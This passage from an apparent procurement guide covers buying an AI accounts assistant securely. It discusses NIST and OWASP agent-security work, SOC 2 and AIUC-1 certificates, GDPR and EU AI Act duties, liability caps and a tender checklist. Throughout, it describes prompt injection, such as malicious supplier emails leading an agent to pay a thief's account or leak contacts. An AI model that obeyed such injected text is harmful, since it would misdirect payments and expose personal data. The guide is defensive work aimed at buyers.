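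NIST hasn't yet finished a set of security controls for agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes NIST's plans to adapt its main catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents, but so far the institute has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. Buyers may know the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, a name NIST dropped in October after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

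Other parts of the institute are still gathering evidence. In January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. In February, NCCoE used *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) to ask companies which standards for agent identity exist and how they might need to change. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's work on agents may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements and checks on vendors. For now, if a vendor describes its agent as "NIST compliant", the manufacturer should ask which document the vendor means.

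NIST's latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), may help with definitions because it sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so a contract that borrows its terms should quote the definitions in full in case the final version differs.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has one list for language models and another for agents. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list for language models, which also includes disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs. The 2026 list for agents begins with "agent goal hijack". The security company Aikido summarises the agent list's main principle as "least agency", giving an agent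 only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. The lists cover risks and countermeasures but don't certify products, so a vendor that claims to cover "the OWASP Top 10" should show a test for each item.

A buyer could also test every part of a product separately and still miss a problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told NIST that certifying components separately can approve a system whose parts cause harm together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a case in which two protected agents followed their plans but passed an injected instruction to a third. The institute also warns that agents built on the same model can fail together. If the manufacturer's email filter and accounts assistant use one model, a single attack might get past both.

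The Frontier Model Forum, which represents model developers, accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks, and that approval requests may create an illusion of oversight when people click through them. It wants guidance to match what each party controls. That is sensible, but a vendor could use it to push work onto customers, so the contract should name the party responsible for each safeguard.

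In June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on technology, published an addendum on AI agents for government agencies. It tells them to assign a human who is accountable for the outcomes, define accountability for data that comes from or goes to outside systems, and keep auditable records. A private company could put the same demands in its invitation to tender.

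### What certificates examine

Vendors often answer security questions by sending a certificate. None of the three certificates buyers are most likely to see would show that the accounts assistant rejects a thief's account number.

| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open | What to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls for security and, if it chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing accuracy | How often an injection succeeds | The full Type 2 report, including exceptions |
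| ISO/IEC 42001 | The policies, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages AI | Whether a particular product is secure | The certificate's scope and the list of controls the organisation applies |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, with adversarial testing | Attacks invented since the test, and the customer's own tools and settings | Results for the version and tools on sale |

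A SOC 2 report is still useful because the manufacturer can learn from it whether the vendor removes former employees' access and reviews changes to its software, both of which affect who could tamper with the payment check. An accountant writes the report against criteria from the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually several months.

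Two parts of a SOC 2 report often get too little attention. One lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. The other names outside companies whose controls the auditor excluded. If the model provider is one of them, the vendor can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even though the auditor examined nothing at the company that processes every supplier's email.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages AI, so two certified vendors could have very different products. A certified vendor should at least be able to produce a risk assessment for the assistant, and the manufacturer can ask whether that assessment covers payments triggered by prompt injection.

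Of the three, AIUC-1 addresses the problem most directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025. Its weakness for buyers is that test results apply only to the setup tested. If the auditor tested the assistant without a payment tool, the certificate provides little evidence about the product the manufacturer plans to use.

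### Legal duties that give a buyer leverage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives even small customers rights that a vendor can't remove through its standard terms, and the UK has kept similar rules. These rules apply here because suppliers' emails contain personal data, such as the names of sales staff and the bank details of sole traders. The manufacturer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is its "processor", and the model provider is usually the vendor's subprocessor.

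Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must limit the vendor to the manufacturer's documented instructions, require it to delete or return the data when the service ends, and let the manufacturer carry out audits. The vendor needs authorisation before it brings in another processor, such as the model provider. If the model provider then fails in its data protection duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the manufacturer, which is especially useful to a company that has no contract with the provider.

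Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a vendor that gives a model access to thousands of strangers' emails would find it hard to argue that testing for injection is unnecessary. Article 33 requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay after learning of it. An email that sends sales contacts to a thief would probably count as a breach. A misdirected payment might not, and company price lists are generally outside the GDPR, so the contract has to cover both.

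Banks and other financial firms in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must cover where data is processed, help during incidents and grounds for termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights of inspection and audit, an exit plan, and the supplier's cooperation in security tests that imitate real attackers. A manufacturer can't invoke DORA, but if its supplier also sells to banks, the supplier has probably accepted such terms already, and the manufacturer can ask for the same ones.

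Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most specific about attacks on AI, but the least useful today because its duties have not yet started. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. The EU postponed these duties this year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include screening job applicants but not paying company invoices. A recruitment department that signs a three-year contract now should therefore require the vendor to meet Article 15 by 2 December 2027.

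### Who should bear the loss

Standard terms usually leave most of the loss with the customer. In 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms both limited liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. They also made customers responsible for deciding whether an output needed human review. Both companies offered to cover certain intellectual property claims, but that wouldn't help after a fraudulent payment. Terms change and large customers negotiate their own, so a buyer has to read the version it will sign.

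Suppose the vendor of the accounts assistant uses the same kind of cap and charges £24,000 a year. If a malicious email causes ten payments of £19,000, the manufacturer loses £190,000 and could recover at most £24,000. It might recover less if the vendor argues that a stolen payment is an indirect loss. The contract should classify misdirected payments, and the cost of investigating them, as direct losses.

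Vendors have reasonable arguments for a cap on liability. Nobody can yet make a model immune to injection, a criminal causes the loss, and the customer decides how much money the assistant can move. When a human clerk is tricked into paying a false invoice, the company usually bears the loss. Unlimited liability on a £24,000 subscription would also force the vendor to charge much more or stop offering a payment tool. Some buyers might be better off without that tool, but others could have used it safely.

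The case for making vendors pay a larger share of losses is also strong. They choose to let the same system read strangers' emails and make payments, and they can fix a weakness for every customer at once. They know that models can be fooled, so a successful injection is a foreseeable failure of the design. A vendor that charges for saving clerks' time is also in an awkward position if its terms make the clerks responsible for catching every mistake. A vendor that pays nothing for losses has less reason to add safeguards that make its product slower or less flexible.

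It seems fairest for the party responsible for the failed safeguard to bear the loss. If the vendor promised to block payments to accounts outside the supplier record and its code let one through, the vendor should pay, up to a cap based on the amount the assistant could move rather than the subscription price. If the manufacturer turned off the check or let the assistant edit the record, the manufacturer should bear the loss. Responsibility is harder to assign when a clerk approved the payment. The manufacturer can fairly bear the loss if the screen clearly showed a mismatch, but the vendor should bear it if the screen showed only "Pay the steel supplier's invoice".

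Some losses will occur even when every promised safeguard works. For example, a false invoice could go undetected because it is just below the contract price. If the vendor has stayed within its promised attack rate, even a costly attack isn't a breach of contract. The contract should state who pays for these losses, and the manufacturer should ask its insurer whether its crime policy covers a payment that software made when no employee was deceived.

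### What smaller customers can realistically get

A company that pays £24,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a large provider to change its liability cap or let auditors into its data centres. It can get the provider's published test results, standard data protection terms, a no-training commitment for business accounts and perhaps a SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. It may not qualify for zero data retention. A small vendor may be more willing to negotiate, but its promise to pay £500,000 is worth little if it has neither the money nor the insurance to cover it.

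Smaller customers have more control over how they use the product than over the vendor's terms. Without the vendor's agreement, the manufacturer can give the assistant a mailbox that receives only invoices and keep supplier records in a system the assistant can't edit. It can also ask its bank for a separate account with its own payment limits and keep the balance low, which limits the loss if the vendor's daily cap fails.

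A small customer can run much of the acceptance test too. It can try a forbidden payee in a trial account, log in as a user with few permissions, and check the export after one task. If the vendor doesn't allow even these tests, the manufacturer can still buy the assistant for reading invoices and leave payments to its staff. Customers could also share the cost of a specialist tester, perhaps through a trade association, if the vendor agrees and each customer checks its own settings.

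### The accounts assistant's requirements on one page

The manufacturer could send the vendor the following page with its invitation to tender. The amounts are examples, and the manufacturer should set its own based on how much it can afford to lose.

1. **Stages.** For the first three months, the assistant prepares payments and staff release them. The manufacturer alone decides whether to allow automatic payments after that.
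2. **Payees.** The payment system refuses any account that isn't in the supplier record. The assistant can't edit the record.
3. **Limits.** Automatic payments may not exceed £1,000 each or £5,000 a day, and must match the contract price. Staff approve everything else, on a screen that shows the requested account beside the one on record.
4. **Access.** The assistant has its own identity. Each task gives it one supplier's emails and contract, and its payment credential expires within an hour.
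5. **Outgoing data.** The assistant emails only the supplier in the current task. Its replies load no outside images, and it never asks staff for a password.
6. **Direct tests.** Every forbidden payment and email fails when testers submit it without the model.
7. **Injection tests.** Specialists make 1,000 attempts across at least 100 scenarios and may revise their attacks. None causes a payment to an unlisted account. At most 15 cause another agreed harm, such as a false report that an invoice matches.
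8. **Ordinary work.** The assistant correctly completes at least 90% of 500 legitimate test invoices, and its safeguards wrongly stop no more than 2%.
9. **Logs.** The vendor exports the retrieved text, tool calls, approvals and model version to the manufacturer's storage every day.
10. **Data.** Neither the vendor nor the model provider trains on the manufacturer's data. Each deletes its copies within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, and the vendor lists any feature with a different period.
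11. **Changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or subcontractor and repeats the tests first. It may make urgent security fixes immediately, but must report them within two working days.
12. **Incidents.** The vendor reports any suspected injection that affects the assistant within 24 hours of learning of it, even if nobody broke into a computer. It also warns the manufacturer about attacks on other customers that use the same weakness.
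13. **Stopping.** The manufacturer can turn off payments and outgoing email at any time without contacting the vendor.
14. **Losses.** The vendor pays for misdirected payments and the cost of investigating them when a safeguard it promised fails, up to £250,000. It shows proof of insurance for that amount.
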